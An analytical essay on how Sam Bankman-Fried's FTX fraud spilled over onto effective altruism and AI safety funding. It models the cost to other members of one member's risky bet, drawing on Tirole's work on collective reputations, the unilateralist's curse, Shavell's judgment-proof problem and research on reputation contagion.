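# How one member's failed gamble harms a whole movement: FTX, effective altruism and AI safety

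## The argument that altruists should take more risks, and how FTX tested it

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to find how to do the most good with money and time. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill co-founded three of its main organisations: the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, these three have together moved over $300 million to charities. People in the movement work on global poverty, factory farming, pandemics and artificial intelligence. Some of them "earn to give", taking well-paid work so that they can donate the proceeds.

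The AI safety field consists of the researchers, charities, funders and policy groups that work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. It overlaps with effective altruism, but some AI safety researchers have never been involved in the movement, and some effective altruists donate only to fight malaria. Still, the movement's donors have paid for a good deal of AI safety work, and in 2022 one of the largest was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the crypto exchange FTX.

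Bankman-Fried took very large risks because of an argument that many others in the movement also accepted. The argument is older than FTX, and most of it is sound.

### From one long shot to thousands

Carl Shulman set out the financial half of the case in 2012, in 80,000 Hours' *Salary or startup?*, using the example of a Google engineer on $120,000 a year who is thinking of founding a company. He took his numbers from the economists Robert Hall and Susan Woodward, who had followed thousands of American start-ups after they received venture capital. In two thirds of these companies the founders' shares ended up worth less than $1 million, but the average founding team made $9.2 million because about 2% of the companies produced roughly half of all the founders' wealth.

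Whether the engineer should want that gamble depends on how quickly extra money loses its value for him, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. At zero, every dollar is worth as much to him as the one before, and the gamble is worth its full $9.2 million. Hall and Woodward calculated that a founding team should be willing to swap the gamble for a guaranteed $2 million at a coefficient of 1, $0.9 million at 2, and $0.6 million at 3. So for someone with ordinary risk aversion who means to spend the money on himself, the gamble loses over 90% of its value, and the salary may be about as good.

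Donations lose their value much more slowly than personal spending, because a tenth donation can vaccinate a tenth child, while a tenth pair of shoes does the engineer little good. Shulman concluded that a donor can often treat a certain gift of $1,000 as equal to a 1 in 10 chance of giving $10,000. This is choosing by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Someone who chooses by expected value alone, and gives no extra weight to avoiding bad or uncertain outcomes, is risk-neutral. Shulman suggested that the engineer stop giving $10,000 from his salary and instead plan to give, for example, half of anything above $10 million that he makes from his company. He cautioned that the argument holds only while the gifts stay small relative to the cause, and that the $9.2 million figure overstates the average founder's prospects because many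 start-ups never raise venture capital.

80,000 Hours' *Be more ambitious* (2021, since revised), by co-founder Benjamin Todd, extends the argument from money to whole careers. Todd writes that helping two people is twice as good as helping one, so a 10% chance of saving 200 lives (20 in expectation) beats a 90% chance of saving 10 (9 in expectation). He also thinks that governments and charities tend to pass up such bets, because an official who funds five excellent long shots that all fail will probably lose their job, whatever the expected value was.

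He adds that if thousands of readers each pursued a project with a 10% chance of success, hundreds would succeed.

Suppose 2,000 readers each take the long shot. On average 200 of them succeed, and the group saves 40,000 lives, against 18,000 if everybody plays safe. If the projects succeed or fail independently, the total also varies little. The standard deviation of the number of successes, a measure of spread, is √(2,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 13, so the group will nearly always have between 160 and 240 successes. Although each reader will probably save nobody, the group will almost certainly save far more people than a cautious group would.

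According to the portfolio argument, altruists should accept high individual risk because many independent bets together give a steady total. This can persuade people who are not convinced by risk neutrality alone. Someone who hates uncertainty can refuse to stake everything on one long shot but gladly belong to a community that makes 2,000 such bets.

But the arithmetic holds only if the projects fail independently of one another and a failed project leaves the other 1,999 unaffected. A quiet failure, such as a start-up that closes and harms only its founders and backers, meets the second condition well enough.

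### How Bankman-Fried used the argument

Bankman-Fried studied physics at MIT and joined the trading firm Jane Street to earn to give. He took the Giving What We Can pledge in 2016, later founded a crypto trading firm, Alameda Research, and founded FTX in 2019. The movement was proud of him, and Todd's original article used him as an example of what aiming high could achieve. Outsiders also associated him with the movement. Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* introduced him as a leading practitioner of effective altruism.

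The fullest record of Bankman-Fried's thinking about risk is 80,000 Hours' *Sam Bankman-Fried on taking a high-risk approach to crypto and doing good* (2022), a long interview recorded that February and released in April. He told Robert Wiblin, then the charity's head of research, that returns to doing good never diminish, and that a donor could probably spend at least $100 billion before running out of good things to buy. Wiblin concluded that "you kind of want to just be risk neutral". He imagined someone who stakes $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing. This would be madness for a person who wanted the money for himself, Wiblin said, but "not so crazy" from an altruistic point of view. Bankman-Fried said he completely agreed.

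He had founded FTX on the same reasoning. According to the 80,000 Hours transcript, he was the most optimistic person at his company about the new exchange, and gave it a 20% chance of being at all successful. The leading exchanges were making a few billion dollars a year, so even a fifth of that in expectation seemed worth leaving a profitable trading firm for.

Sam Bankman-Fried gave students similar advice in a talk to Stanford's effective altruism group, which *SBF, extreme risk-taking, expected value, and effective altruism* (2022) quotes at length. He said that anyone earning to give who rated their odds of reaching their target above 30% was almost certainly not being ambitious enough, and that they should expect their median donation to be zero or close to it. He justified this with the portfolio argument, saying that "we're trying to maximize our collective total impact".

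The speakers in these conversations treat having no impact as the worst result of failure. Bankman-Fried thought that the movement had been too conservative, partly because people find it demoralising, and a bad look, to attempt something great and have no impact at all. When Wiblin asked whether he worried about blowback to his political donations, he said he did, but that there was a limit to how much sense it made to worry about "the PR of having positive impact". A listener had asked about the danger of one man holding perhaps a third of all the wealth committed to effective altruism. The listener was concerned that people would avoid antagonising him, and the discussion that followed was about diversity of opinion. Wiblin had asked earlier how likely Bankman-Fried was to end up giving less than $1 billion because things fell apart. Bankman-Fried put the odds below 10%, and they moved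 on to the upside and the grants he had already made.

The two men did discuss what happens when a large funder leaves, but their example was the MacArthur Foundation, which had cut its grants for nuclear security. Wiblin observed that organisations and careers built on that money could decay before anybody replaced it. Bankman-Fried agreed and was looking into stepping in.

### The collapse of FTX

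In the interview, Wiblin introduced Bankman-Fried as the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist projects. Nick Beckstead, who had spent years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, ran Bankman-Fried's foundation. Its main programme for long-term causes was the FTX Future Fund, which supported AI safety among other things. The foundation hoped to give away more than $100 million in 2022. Bankman-Fried linked that sum to AI and pandemic risk in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Sam Bankman-Fried*.

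FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the whole staff of the Future Fund resigned. A Manhattan jury convicted Bankman-Fried in November 2023 on two counts of fraud and five of conspiracy. In March 2024, Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. Protos' *Sam Bankman-Fried needs favor from Trump after failed appeal* gives the losses the court found: more than $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for Alameda's lenders.

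He is still contesting the verdict. His lawyers argued on appeal that Kaplan had wrongly excluded evidence that FTX had enough assets to cover its customers' withdrawals. In June 2026 three appeal judges unanimously rejected this, ruling that he defrauded the customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, even if he firmly believed he could return it. He petitioned the US Supreme Court on 10 September 2026 (Varona, *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*, 2026). He argues that customers have since got their money back with substantial interest, and that the forfeiture breaks the constitutional ban on excessive fines (The Block, *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction*, 2026). The government has until 16 November to respond (EconoTimes, *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts*, 2026). He has also asked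 President Trump for a pardon, which Trump has publicly declined to give, according to Protos. As things stand, he becomes eligible for release in 2044.

FTX's collapse was arguably a test of the portfolio argument, even though it involved a crime. Neither Shulman nor Todd ever advised anybody to take customers' deposits, which matters for assigning blame, but the fraud was closely connected to the gambling. Prosecutors said that Bankman-Fried took the deposits to cover losses at Alameda. The Spokesman-Review's *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction* quotes Kaplan as saying at the sentencing that he "made a very bad bet about the likelihood of getting caught".

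It is harder to judge how much the movement's ideas contributed to Bankman-Fried's conduct. *SBF, extreme risk-taking, expected value, and effective altruism* argues that personality probably explains a lot, but that ideas from effective altruism supplied part of the motive for his risk-taking. The evidence for this is mostly what he said in public while he was courting the movement's approval, so it supports a link between the ideas and his appetite for risk better than a link between the ideas and the fraud. His conduct harmed the people who shared his causes, however much the ideas contributed to it.

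### What the advice warned about, and what it missed

Todd qualified his advice to take more risks. In the version of his article that was current when FTX fell, he already told readers to be careful with any project that might do serious harm, and mostly to avoid such projects. The article's slogan put limiting downsides ahead of chasing upsides. But Todd also contrasted charitable work with start-ups and investing, where he wrote that losses are normally limited to the original investment. FTX was a start-up, and its losses went beyond that. *SBF, extreme risk-taking, expected value, and effective altruism* also notes that the article's backup plans were all personal, such as savings, health and a job to go back to, with none for customers, employees, investors or the charities that might come to depend on a donor's plans.

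Todd has since revised the article substantially, removing the references to Bankman-Fried and the sentence about start-ups. In the opening summary, he now advises readers to eliminate paths that might cause significant harm before they aim high, and he says that altruists should not be entirely risk-neutral. He would accept a 20% chance of donating $20 million in place of a certain $2 million, since the gamble is worth twice as much in expectation. He doubts that a 20% chance of $10 billion is a good exchange for a certain $2 billion, because the expected sums are equal and $10 billion is harder to spend well. He warns that the case for taking risks is weaker still if one altruist's gambles are correlated with those of others, as they will be if they follow the stock market. He has also added that success in finance or politics can corrupt people.

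In *Be more ambitious*, Todd still lists a ruined reputation as a personal downside, alongside damaged health, because it might prevent the reader from trying again. The article considers only the reputation of the person who took the risk, but it does refer readers to a separate article on accidental harm, which discusses how to avoid setting back their cause.

Wiblin had already gone further two weeks after the bankruptcy. In *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving*, Wiblin (2022) withdrew the words "totally rational", which he had used in the episode's description to praise choosing a 10% chance of donating $15 billion over a certain $1 billion. He would lean towards the certain billion himself. He would still choose a 10% chance of $15 million over a certain $1 million, because amounts that small would not swamp the causes he cares about.

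Misha Yagudin, replying to Wiblin, thought that altruists probably should take the chance of $15 billion. He argued that the safe choice would be right only if the extra money cut the good done by each further dollar to about a third or less, and he did not believe it would. Their disagreement depends on facts about what large sums can buy, which are separate from what a donor's failure does to other people.

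Wiblin's more important admission was that in the interview he had treated zero as the worst possible outcome. He wrote that a donor who stakes everything can end up "far below zero", because people will have built organisations and careers expecting the money. He regretted not asking Bankman-Fried anything that would have brought this out. He explained in the comments that before the collapse he had seen seeking upside and avoiding harm as more distinct issues than he did afterwards.

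### Bets that fail together and bets that harm each other

Wiblin and Todd both warn about correlation, but that is only part of the lesson of FTX. Correlated bets fail together because they share a cause. For example, a recession can hurt two donors' businesses in the same year without either business harming the other.

In the example of the 2,000 readers, if every pair of projects has a correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation of the number of successes rises from about 13 to about 190, nearly as large as the average of 200. The average stays the same, so the group still expects to save 40,000 lives, but it loses its protection against a very bad year, which matters if charities cannot survive one. The group can reduce this risk as investors do, by spreading its bets over things that do not rise and fall together.

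Something like this happened in 2022. Yagudin estimated the movement's wealth at about $60 billion around the time of the interview and about $20 billion in late November. 80,000 Hours had put Bankman-Fried's fortune at about $20 billion. If these figures are even roughly right, his losses explain only about half of the $40 billion fall, and other donors must have lost heavily in the same months.

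Spillover is the harm or benefit that one member's bet causes to others who had no part in it. A charity with sound finances, an honest director and no exposure to crypto might still lose donors or recruits after someone else's scandal. If it accepted money from the person responsible, a bankruptcy court may order it to return the gift. Such losses lower the average outcome as well as widening the range of outcomes, so the expected value of the original bet should include them, though the gambler's own calculation leaves them out.

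Spreading the bets does not reduce the risk of a scandal that harms everybody, and adding more bets can increase it. Suppose that one long shot in a thousand ends in such a scandal. The danger is negligible for a single reader, but in a community of 2,000 such readers the chance of at least one scandal is about 86%, even if the projects are all independent. The large numbers that made the total so dependable also make it likely that somebody in the group will do the damage. Wiblin judged in November 2022, from the news reports then available, that FTX had set back all the causes that some of its staff said they wanted to help.

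## The expected value of a bet when its failure also harms others

To include spillover in the calculation, start with what the gambler already counts. A bet costs c and pays G with probability p, so the person who takes it values it at pG − c. Now suppose that the bet also has a probability q of ending in a scandal, which is a failure that involves serious harm or wrongdoing, becomes public, and leads outsiders to blame people who had nothing to do with it. The taker belongs to a community of N members, and each of the other N − 1 does an amount of good v every year. A scandal reduces that amount by a share d for T years. The full expected value of the bet is

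pG − c − q·d·T·(N − 1)·v

The last term is the probability of a scandal multiplied by all the good that the other members then fail to do.

In this invented example, the unit is the good that one ordinary member does in a year (v = 1). The bet uses up one year's work (c = 1) and has a 10% chance of producing 50 years' worth of good (G = 50). It also has a 2% chance of causing a scandal that makes every other member 10% less effective for one year (d = 10%, T = 1). The taker expects a net gain of 10% × 50 − 1 = 4 years' worth of good. Each of the other members faces an expected loss of 2% × 10% = 0.002 of a year's work, or about half a working day.

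| Other members | Value the taker sees | Expected harm to others | Full value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | +4 | 1 | +3 |
| 2,000 | +4 | 4 | 0 |
| 4,000 | +4 | 8 | −4 |

The bet is the same in every row. Someone taking it could examine it carefully and still get the sign of its expected value wrong, because half a working day per person is too small to notice until someone multiplies it by 4,000.

The break-even point is sensitive to the inputs. If the damage lasts four years, the bet stops being worthwhile at 500 other members. If a scandal reduces the others' output by only 1%, the bet remains worthwhile up to 20,000. Nobody knows q or d for a real venture that precisely, so the formula is more useful for identifying which unknowns matter than for making decisions.

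### Why size helps the portfolio argument and raises this cost

As the example of the 2,000 readers showed, taking many independent bets makes the total more predictable but doesn't improve the average bet. In the new example, each bet is still worth +4 to its taker, but the harm it can do to others grows in proportion to their number. A larger community's total is therefore more predictable, but each bet is worth less once the harm to others is counted.

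This assumes that d stays the same as the community grows, which is doubtful. Outsiders learn less about a group from one member out of 4,000 than from one out of 40, and people who read about a doctor's crime don't usually conclude much about medicine. If d is inversely proportional to the number of members, the total harm from a scandal is the same in a community of any size, and the table above is wrong. The argument therefore depends on outsiders treating the person at fault as representative even when the group is large. They seem more likely to do so when he is famous for belonging to it, or when its organisations have presented him as a model, as 80,000 Hours did with Bankman-Fried.

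### A hundred people take the same bet

If 100 members take the bet independently, an average of 10 succeed, and the group's expected net gain is 400. The chance that at least one member causes a scandal is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, and the average number of scandals is two.

Suppose the damage compounds, so each scandal cuts the other members' remaining output by 10%. Two scandals leave 81% and three leave 73%. The expected output left is (1 − 0.02 × 0.1)^100, or about 82%. In a community with 4,000 members besides the takers, the 18% loss is about 725 years of work, more than the 400 years the takers gain. With 2,000 others, the loss is about 363 years, so the bets have a slightly positive expected value.

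This result depends heavily on two assumptions. One is that a fifth scandal does the same proportional damage as the first. If the public can lose its good opinion of the movement only once, and later scandals do no damage, the expected output left is about 91%. The loss with 4,000 others then falls to about 347, and the hundred bets become worth taking. But a second scandal might do more damage than the first, by persuading outsiders that the first was no accident.

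The other assumption is that every scandal does equal damage. Suppose instead that nine scandals in ten do almost no damage, and the tenth stops all the other members' work for a year. The average damage is still 10% and the expected output is still 82%, but the community has about an 82% chance of losing almost nothing and an 18% chance of losing a year's work. A risk-neutral person would be indifferent between the two cases, but a charity with three months of reserves would not.

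The example also assumes that most members are not betting. If all 4,000 took the bet in addition to their ordinary work, they would expect to gain 16,000 and could lose at most 4,000 of ordinary output, so the winnings would exceed the losses even if scandal were constant. But this is true only if the scandals don't harm the winning projects. If those projects also need donors, recruits and the trust of officials, the roughly 80 scandals the community should expect would destroy nearly all of the winnings too.

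### Quiet failures and scandals

The result depends on q, which is probably close to zero for most of the careers that the portfolio argument recommends. Shulman's engineer might found a company that closes, or a researcher might spend three years on an idea that doesn't work. In the example, a bet that can fail only in ways like these, without harming other members, is worth +4 in a community of any size. A very small chance of scandal changes little. With 4,000 other members, the break-even value of q is 1%, and at one in 10,000 the expected harm to others is only 0.04. The formula therefore gives little reason to discourage the typical ambitious graduate.

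A bet is worrying when the person taking it holds other people's money, can injure bystanders, or relies on public trust that a lie would destroy. Fame makes the bet worse by raising d. An exchange that holds billions of dollars of customers' deposits and is run by the movement's best-known donor has all of these features, so it is a worrying bet even without a precise estimate of q.

A donor who loses a fortune honestly causes no scandal, but the organisations that planned around the money still suffer, as Wiblin pointed out after the collapse. *SBF, extreme risk-taking, expected value, and effective altruism* considers what might have happened if FTX had not used customers' money to bail out Alameda. Both companies might have failed anyway, but depositors would probably have suffered much less. If they had failed, the movement would still have lost its largest new funder, but it would not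 have had a fraud to explain.

### Why outsiders judge members by their group

The formula assumes that d is above zero, meaning that outsiders punish people who did nothing wrong. This can be rational. In *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, Tirole (1993) starts from the fact that outsiders see only part of anyone's past, so they fill the gaps with what they know about the group. They could ignore the group if they saw a member's whole past. If they saw none of it, no member would have a reason to protect the group's name.

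In Tirole's model, an employer gives a worker either a valuable task, which a cheat would ruin, or a lesser task, where cheating does less harm. Some workers never cheat and some always do. The rest are opportunists, who compare the gain from cheating now with the loss of valuable tasks later. The employer doesn't always find out if a worker has cheated before.

In an invented example, half the workers are honest, 10% are dishonest and 40% are opportunists. Employers fail to detect half of the cheaters, and they offer the valuable task only to someone who is at least 75% likely to behave. If the opportunists behave, a worker with a clean record is about 95% likely to be safe (90 out of 95). If the opportunists cheat, the figure is 67% (50 out of 75), so employers stop trusting clean records and opportunists gain nothing by keeping one. Either situation can sustain itself if the opportunists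 care enough about the future, so the same people can have a good or a bad collective reputation, depending on what came before.

Tirole then introduces a one-off temptation so large that all the opportunists cheat once. Their records are now spoiled, so they keep cheating, and employers become suspicious of everybody. Newcomers cannot prove that they are new. If they must wait long enough to be trusted, they too do better by cheating, and the suspicion continues after everyone who caused it is gone. A one-period crackdown has no lasting benefit in this example. Tirole presents it only as an example, not as a general proof that reputations fall faster than they recover. The journal version, Tirole (1996), derives the conditions under which a group can rebuild its reputation.

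So T, the duration of the damage, might be much longer than a year. The model gives less support for a large d, because in Tirole's shock the opportunists all cheat together, whereas the fraud at FTX was the work of one member and a few colleagues. An outsider who knew that a movement had thousands of members, and judged them only by their average conduct, would barely change their mind about the rest after one fraud. They would change it much only if they thought the fraud revealed something the members share, such as their ideas about risk or their judgement about whom to trust. Tirole's reasoning also suggests that the harm should fall mostly on members whom outsiders can't check individually, so an established researcher with a long public record should lose less than a student who has just joined.

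### Who ends up taking the harmful bets

A member who cares about the others can still take a harmful bet, because members can only estimate a bet's full value. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why errors in these estimates don't cancel out. It describes several people who all want only the common good and could each take the same action alone. Each of them estimates the action's value with some random error, so whether anyone takes it depends on the most optimistic person in the group.

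If each of N people independently has a probability e of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the chance that somebody goes ahead is 1 − (1 − e)^N. If the action's true value is below zero by the size of a typical error (one standard deviation), e is about 16%, and the chance that somebody goes ahead is about 50% with four people and 97% with twenty. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same, and the rabbits would have arrived if any one of them had thought it harmless.

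The curse applies only loosely to FTX, because few people in the movement could have built a crypto exchange. It applies better to the community as a whole, since thousands of members can each start a venture without asking the others, and those who most underestimate q are the most likely to start a dangerous one. Bankman-Fried was unusually optimistic about FTX's chance of success, but that is little evidence of how likely he thought a scandal was.

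To counter the curse, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity: people who could act alone should be more reluctant to do so. They can share their information, defer to a vote or an existing institution, or demand a higher estimated value before acting. In one version of the model, each person in a group of two should act only if their estimate is above 0.54 standard deviations. In a group of four, the threshold rises to 1.

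The worry is that this would also have stopped many good things. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought it wrong, and say they are unsure whether the principle would have done more good than harm historically. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes this as a concession that the historical record does not support the principle, which is a bit stronger than what Bostrom and colleagues wrote. They suggest that successful mavericks may be more memorable than failed ones, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that some excess of unilateral action was useful. Still, a community that vetoed every venture with a noticeable q would lose some of its best ones.

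The curse affects even people who care only about the common good. The economics of law identified an older problem with people who also care about themselves. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) points out that someone with $30,000 can lose only $30,000, so he treats causing $100,000 of damage the same as causing $30,000. Such people take part in risky activities too often, and they take too little care when they do. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of a person with $100,000 who runs a 1% risk of doing $1 million of harm. If the activity is worth $5,000 to him, he will go ahead, because he expects to pay only $1,000 even though the expected harm is $10,000.

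A member of a movement is in a similar position with its reputation. In the example with 4,000 others, a scandal destroys 400 years of other people's work. Even if it also ended the taker's forty-year career, the taker would lose only a tenth as much as the others combined. The courts don't compensate the others for this loss. The $11 billion that Judge Kaplan ordered Bankman-Fried to forfeit is roughly the sum of the losses that Protos lists for customers, investors and lenders, which leaves nothing for a charity that lost donors because of him.

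Shavell also found that a risk-neutral person whose assets are smaller than the harm they might do will never choose to buy liability insurance, because part of the premium would cover losses they would not otherwise have to pay. A sincere altruist is supposed to take harm to strangers into account even when no one can make them pay for it, but it is unclear how many people do so when their own company is at stake.

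### Is risk neutrality to blame?

A risk-neutral altruist can accept all of this and remain risk-neutral. The formula includes no penalty for uncertainty, and with 4,000 other members the risk-neutral choice is to decline the bet. Someone who takes it because they calculate its value as +4 has left out the harm to those members. A more risk-averse person could make the same mistake about a safer bet.

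This objection is correct but incomplete. A community should tell its members to count the harm to others, not only to be more cautious. Advice only to be more cautious would discourage the engineer's start-up, which threatens nobody else, and might do nothing about a profitable and apparently safe business with a hidden fraud.

But some versions of risk neutrality make the omitted harm larger. The blog post *Risk neutrality in EA* distinguishes risk neutrality about wellbeing, which it describes as fairly reasonable, from risk neutrality about dollars, which it calls dangerous if taken to its logical conclusion. Suppose a gambler can repeatedly bet at even odds with a 51% chance of winning. To maximise his expected wealth, he should stake everything each time. After ten rounds his expected wealth is 22% higher than at the start, but he has only about a 0.12% chance of having any money left.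 Under the Kelly criterion, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, he would stake 2% of his wealth each time. According to the post, Bankman-Fried apparently argued for staking more than the Kelly amount.

A gambler who acts alone loses only his stake when he is ruined, so an expected value based on his own gains and losses is accurate. But if hundreds of people depend on him or are publicly associated with him, a strategy that almost guarantees his ruin will very likely harm them too. He could in principle subtract their losses and remain risk-neutral, but he would then no longer value money linearly. The dollars that keep him solvent would be worth more than the others, so he would stop staking everything.

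The post adds that a risk-neutral donor who thought that good done was proportional to money spent would give everything to the single best cause, despite the risk of relying on only one. The FTX Future Fund gave to several causes. So Bankman-Fried may not have followed his own theory consistently, or he may have thought that each cause had diminishing returns, which would make the theory less extreme than he made it sound.

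### Success also spreads

The formula counts the harm a bet does to others but not the benefits, which looks unfair. A famous success can bring a movement recruits, donors and invitations from officials. In Tirole's model, a collective reputation can also be good, and an honest newcomer then benefits from the behaviour of people they have never met.

In the example, success has a probability of 10% and scandal 2%. A success that raises the other members' output by 2% for a year would therefore offset the expected harm from a scandal that lowers it by 10%. If a success raises their output by more than that, the true value of the bet is above +4, and the larger the community, the more reason it has to encourage the bet.

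The two may not cancel so neatly. If the bet's payoff G consists of donations that let the other members do more good, G already includes much of that benefit, and adding it again would count it twice. The gains may also fade sooner than the losses, as in Tirole's example of the failed crackdown. And the benefits of association can come from the same publicity that later does the damage. While FTX was growing, Bankman-Fried's fame presumably helped effective altruism, but it also raised d, because people who had never heard of the movement's other members would hear of them through him.

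Whether the harm is larger on balance depends on how p times the benefit of a success compares with q times the damage of a scandal, and only measurement can settle that. But if a bet can't cause a scandal when it fails, any credit for its success is a pure gain, and leaving that credit out makes the bet look worse than it is.

### Was FTX a failed bet or a crime?

The FTX case may not be evidence about risk at all, since many people take enormous risks honestly and a dishonest person can do damage from a safe job. In the formula, q should include only the extra chance of scandal that comes from taking the bet. If Bankman-Fried would have deceived people in any career, his case shows that dishonest members can do a movement great harm, but it gives an honest founder no reason to revise their own q.

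The law supports part of this. The appeal judges who upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction in June 2026 relied on *Kousisis v. United States*, a 2025 case in which, according to The Block, the Supreme Court ruled that wire fraud does not require an intent to cause a net economic loss. On that reasoning, he would have been guilty even if all his investments had paid off and every customer had withdrawn their money in full.

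Bankman-Fried's petition to the Supreme Court, as quoted by The Block, describes FTX and Alameda as "temporarily illiquid", meaning short of cash but not of assets. If that is right, the bets had not really failed. So neither he nor the courts describe a simple losing bet, although the courts' account is much better supported.

A reasonable reply to the objection is that large bets create pressure to hide losses. A founder whose employees, grantees and reputation depend on his being worth billions has a great deal to lose by admitting to a shortfall, and he may hope that the next trade will cover it. Three of Bankman-Fried's closest deputies testified that he directed them to drain customer deposits to cover shortfalls at Alameda, according to Protos. If the fraud happened this way, it was a consequence of the failed bets, and q rises with the size of the losses a venture can suffer.

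But this explanation can't be complete, because trading losses don't account for his personal spending. Circuit Judge Barrington Parker wrote that Bankman-Fried was using FTX as "his own personal piggy bank" while he reassured customers that their funds were safe, and The Spokesman-Review reports that the spending included real estate and political contributions. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) also mentions unauthorised spending for his personal benefit. The deputies had also pleaded guilty and were cooperating with the government, which gave them a reason to emphasise his role. And a single case cannot show how often people who lose huge sums hide their losses. That would require comparing him with founders who lost similar amounts and admitted it.

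Even if his character was fixed beforehand, the venture increased the harm he could do. An equally dishonest employee of a small charity might have stolen the petty cash, but would not have had access to $8 billion of customers' deposits.

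## How blame passes from one member to a whole group

In the formula for a bet's full value, d is the share of other members' work that a scandal destroys. Several things have to happen before d rises above zero. An outsider, perhaps a donor, student or official, hears about the failure and puts the culprit into a category, such as crypto founders or effective altruists. The outsider decides that the culprit is typical of that category and therefore trusts its other members less, especially those too obscure to judge separately, and gives them less money, time or attention.

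The process can stop at any of these points. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of a movement's potential donors hear about a fraud, half of those connect the culprit with the movement, 40% of those think he is typical of it, and this last group cuts its giving by 30%. The movement loses 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 4.8% of its donations. If only 10% of those who heard the news connected him with the movement, the loss would be just under 1%. In a real scandal the steps are harder to separate, because one newspaper article may report the crime, name the movement and suggest that its ideas explain it.

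Most research on how blame spreads from one member to a group concerns companies. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, use the term "reputation commons", from earlier work by King, Lenox and Barnett. The term compares an industry's good name to a fishery or a common pasture, which one careless user can spoil for everybody. An industry has such a commons when outsiders can't judge each firm on its own conduct, so one firm's actions change what they think of another.

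Innocent firms can also suffer even when nobody's opinion of them has changed. Barnett and King give the example of the American government, which charged all chemical producers a fee to clean up toxic waste dumps because it could not tell which firms had contributed to them. Activists angry about working conditions singled out Nike and Starbucks, although the two companies' suppliers treated workers no worse than their rivals' suppliers did. Similarly, an official might believe that nearly all effective altruists are honest and still avoid them all because checking each one is too much trouble.

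### Hearing the news and choosing a category

Repeated publicity can do more damage than a single report. Greve, who studied a scandal at the Swedish financial company Skandia with Stefan Jonsson and Takako Fujiwara-Greve, writes that each mention of the scandal led customers to withdraw money from the firm. He suggests that with more mentions, either more people knew about the scandal or more people lost patience. If people lose patience, a story can keep doing harm after everyone has heard it. The court cases have kept FTX in the news for nearly four years.

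Innocent parties sometimes add to the publicity themselves. The American Marketing Association (2017), summarising research on car recalls, warns that advertisements apologising for a recall may only draw more attention to the crisis. Victoria University of Wellington's *Report offers advice for avoiding 'crisis contagion'* makes a similar point about denials. Its expert, Dr Laufer, advises a company to deny involvement if people already link it to somebody else's crisis, and otherwise to keep quiet.

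Once people have heard about a failure, how far the blame spreads depends largely on which category they put it in. In the car research, negative talk about one model was most likely to hurt others when the troubled brand dominated the market, or when the cars came from the same country or shared a name. These similarities are mostly superficial. Buyers can see that two models share a name, but not whether they have different brakes. A 1% increase in concerns about a rival model cost a car maker about $3.8 million a month in sales.

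A shared ethical claim can also be the category through which blame spreads. Laufer warns that a crisis at a company that presents itself as a fair-trade supplier may spread to other fair-trade companies, though he does not report a measured effect here. A fair-trade coffee importer and a fair-trade clothing maker may have nothing in common except their ethical claims, so this case resembles effective altruism more closely than car recalls do.

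Everyone belongs to several categories, and outsiders can choose among them. Bankman-Fried was a crypto founder, a former Wall Street trader, a political donor and an effective altruist. Someone who thought of him mainly as a crypto founder would have become more suspicious of crypto exchanges, not malaria charities. But interviewers had been introducing him as an effective altruist well before anyone knew of a crime, so their audiences already knew him by that label when the news broke. To connect him with AI safety, an outsider would also have had to know what his foundation had funded.

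Blame can spread through shared money or business, even between parties that don't resemble each other. Some consumers boycotted Ford after the scandal over Firestone's tyres, although Ford made the cars they were fitted to, not the tyres themselves. A charity that accepted a grant from FTX was in a similar position, because its name appeared on a list of grants even if it had no views about crypto or risk.

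### When one case seems typical

One member's fraud reflects strongly on the others only if it seems to come from something they share, and it can seem that way when the group's beliefs appear to explain the crime.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 5% chance that a movement's ideas encourage fraud. Suppose also that the chance of one of its famous members committing a huge fraud in a given decade is 10% if the ideas encourage fraud and 1% if they don't. By Bayes' rule, one such fraud should raise the outsider's suspicion to about 34%. But if the culprit's line of business is so prone to fraud that the chance would be 5% even with harmless ideas, and still 10% with harmful ones, the same crime raises the suspicion only to about 10%. These figures are invented too, but they show that a fraud is much weaker evidence against a movement's ideas when something else might explain it. Bankman-Fried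 had explained his appetite for risk in the movement's own vocabulary, in recorded interviews, so it was easy to blame the movement's ideas for his conduct, whether or not they were the cause.

People often neglect other explanations for a failure. Monga and John (2008) criticise earlier research on negative publicity for leaving out context, which can divert blame from the company in the news. In their example, again Firestone, consumers could have blamed the tyre failures on wrong inflation or bad fitting on Ford Explorers. By the same reasoning, someone who knew how many crypto companies failed in 2022 might blame the movement less for FTX. But context doesn't always help the innocent, since some of the facts about use and fitting that would clear Firestone could shift blame to Ford.

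A scandal does more harm to a group that people don't know well. Barnett and King quote the risk researchers Slovic and Weber, who observed that a train wreck can kill many people without much social disturbance, because people think they understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear waste store can cause disproportionate alarm if people take it as a sign of worse to come. A banker's fraud is more like the train wreck, because people already know that some bankers steal. Most people who read about FTX had probably never met an effective altruist, and they had little else to judge the movement by.

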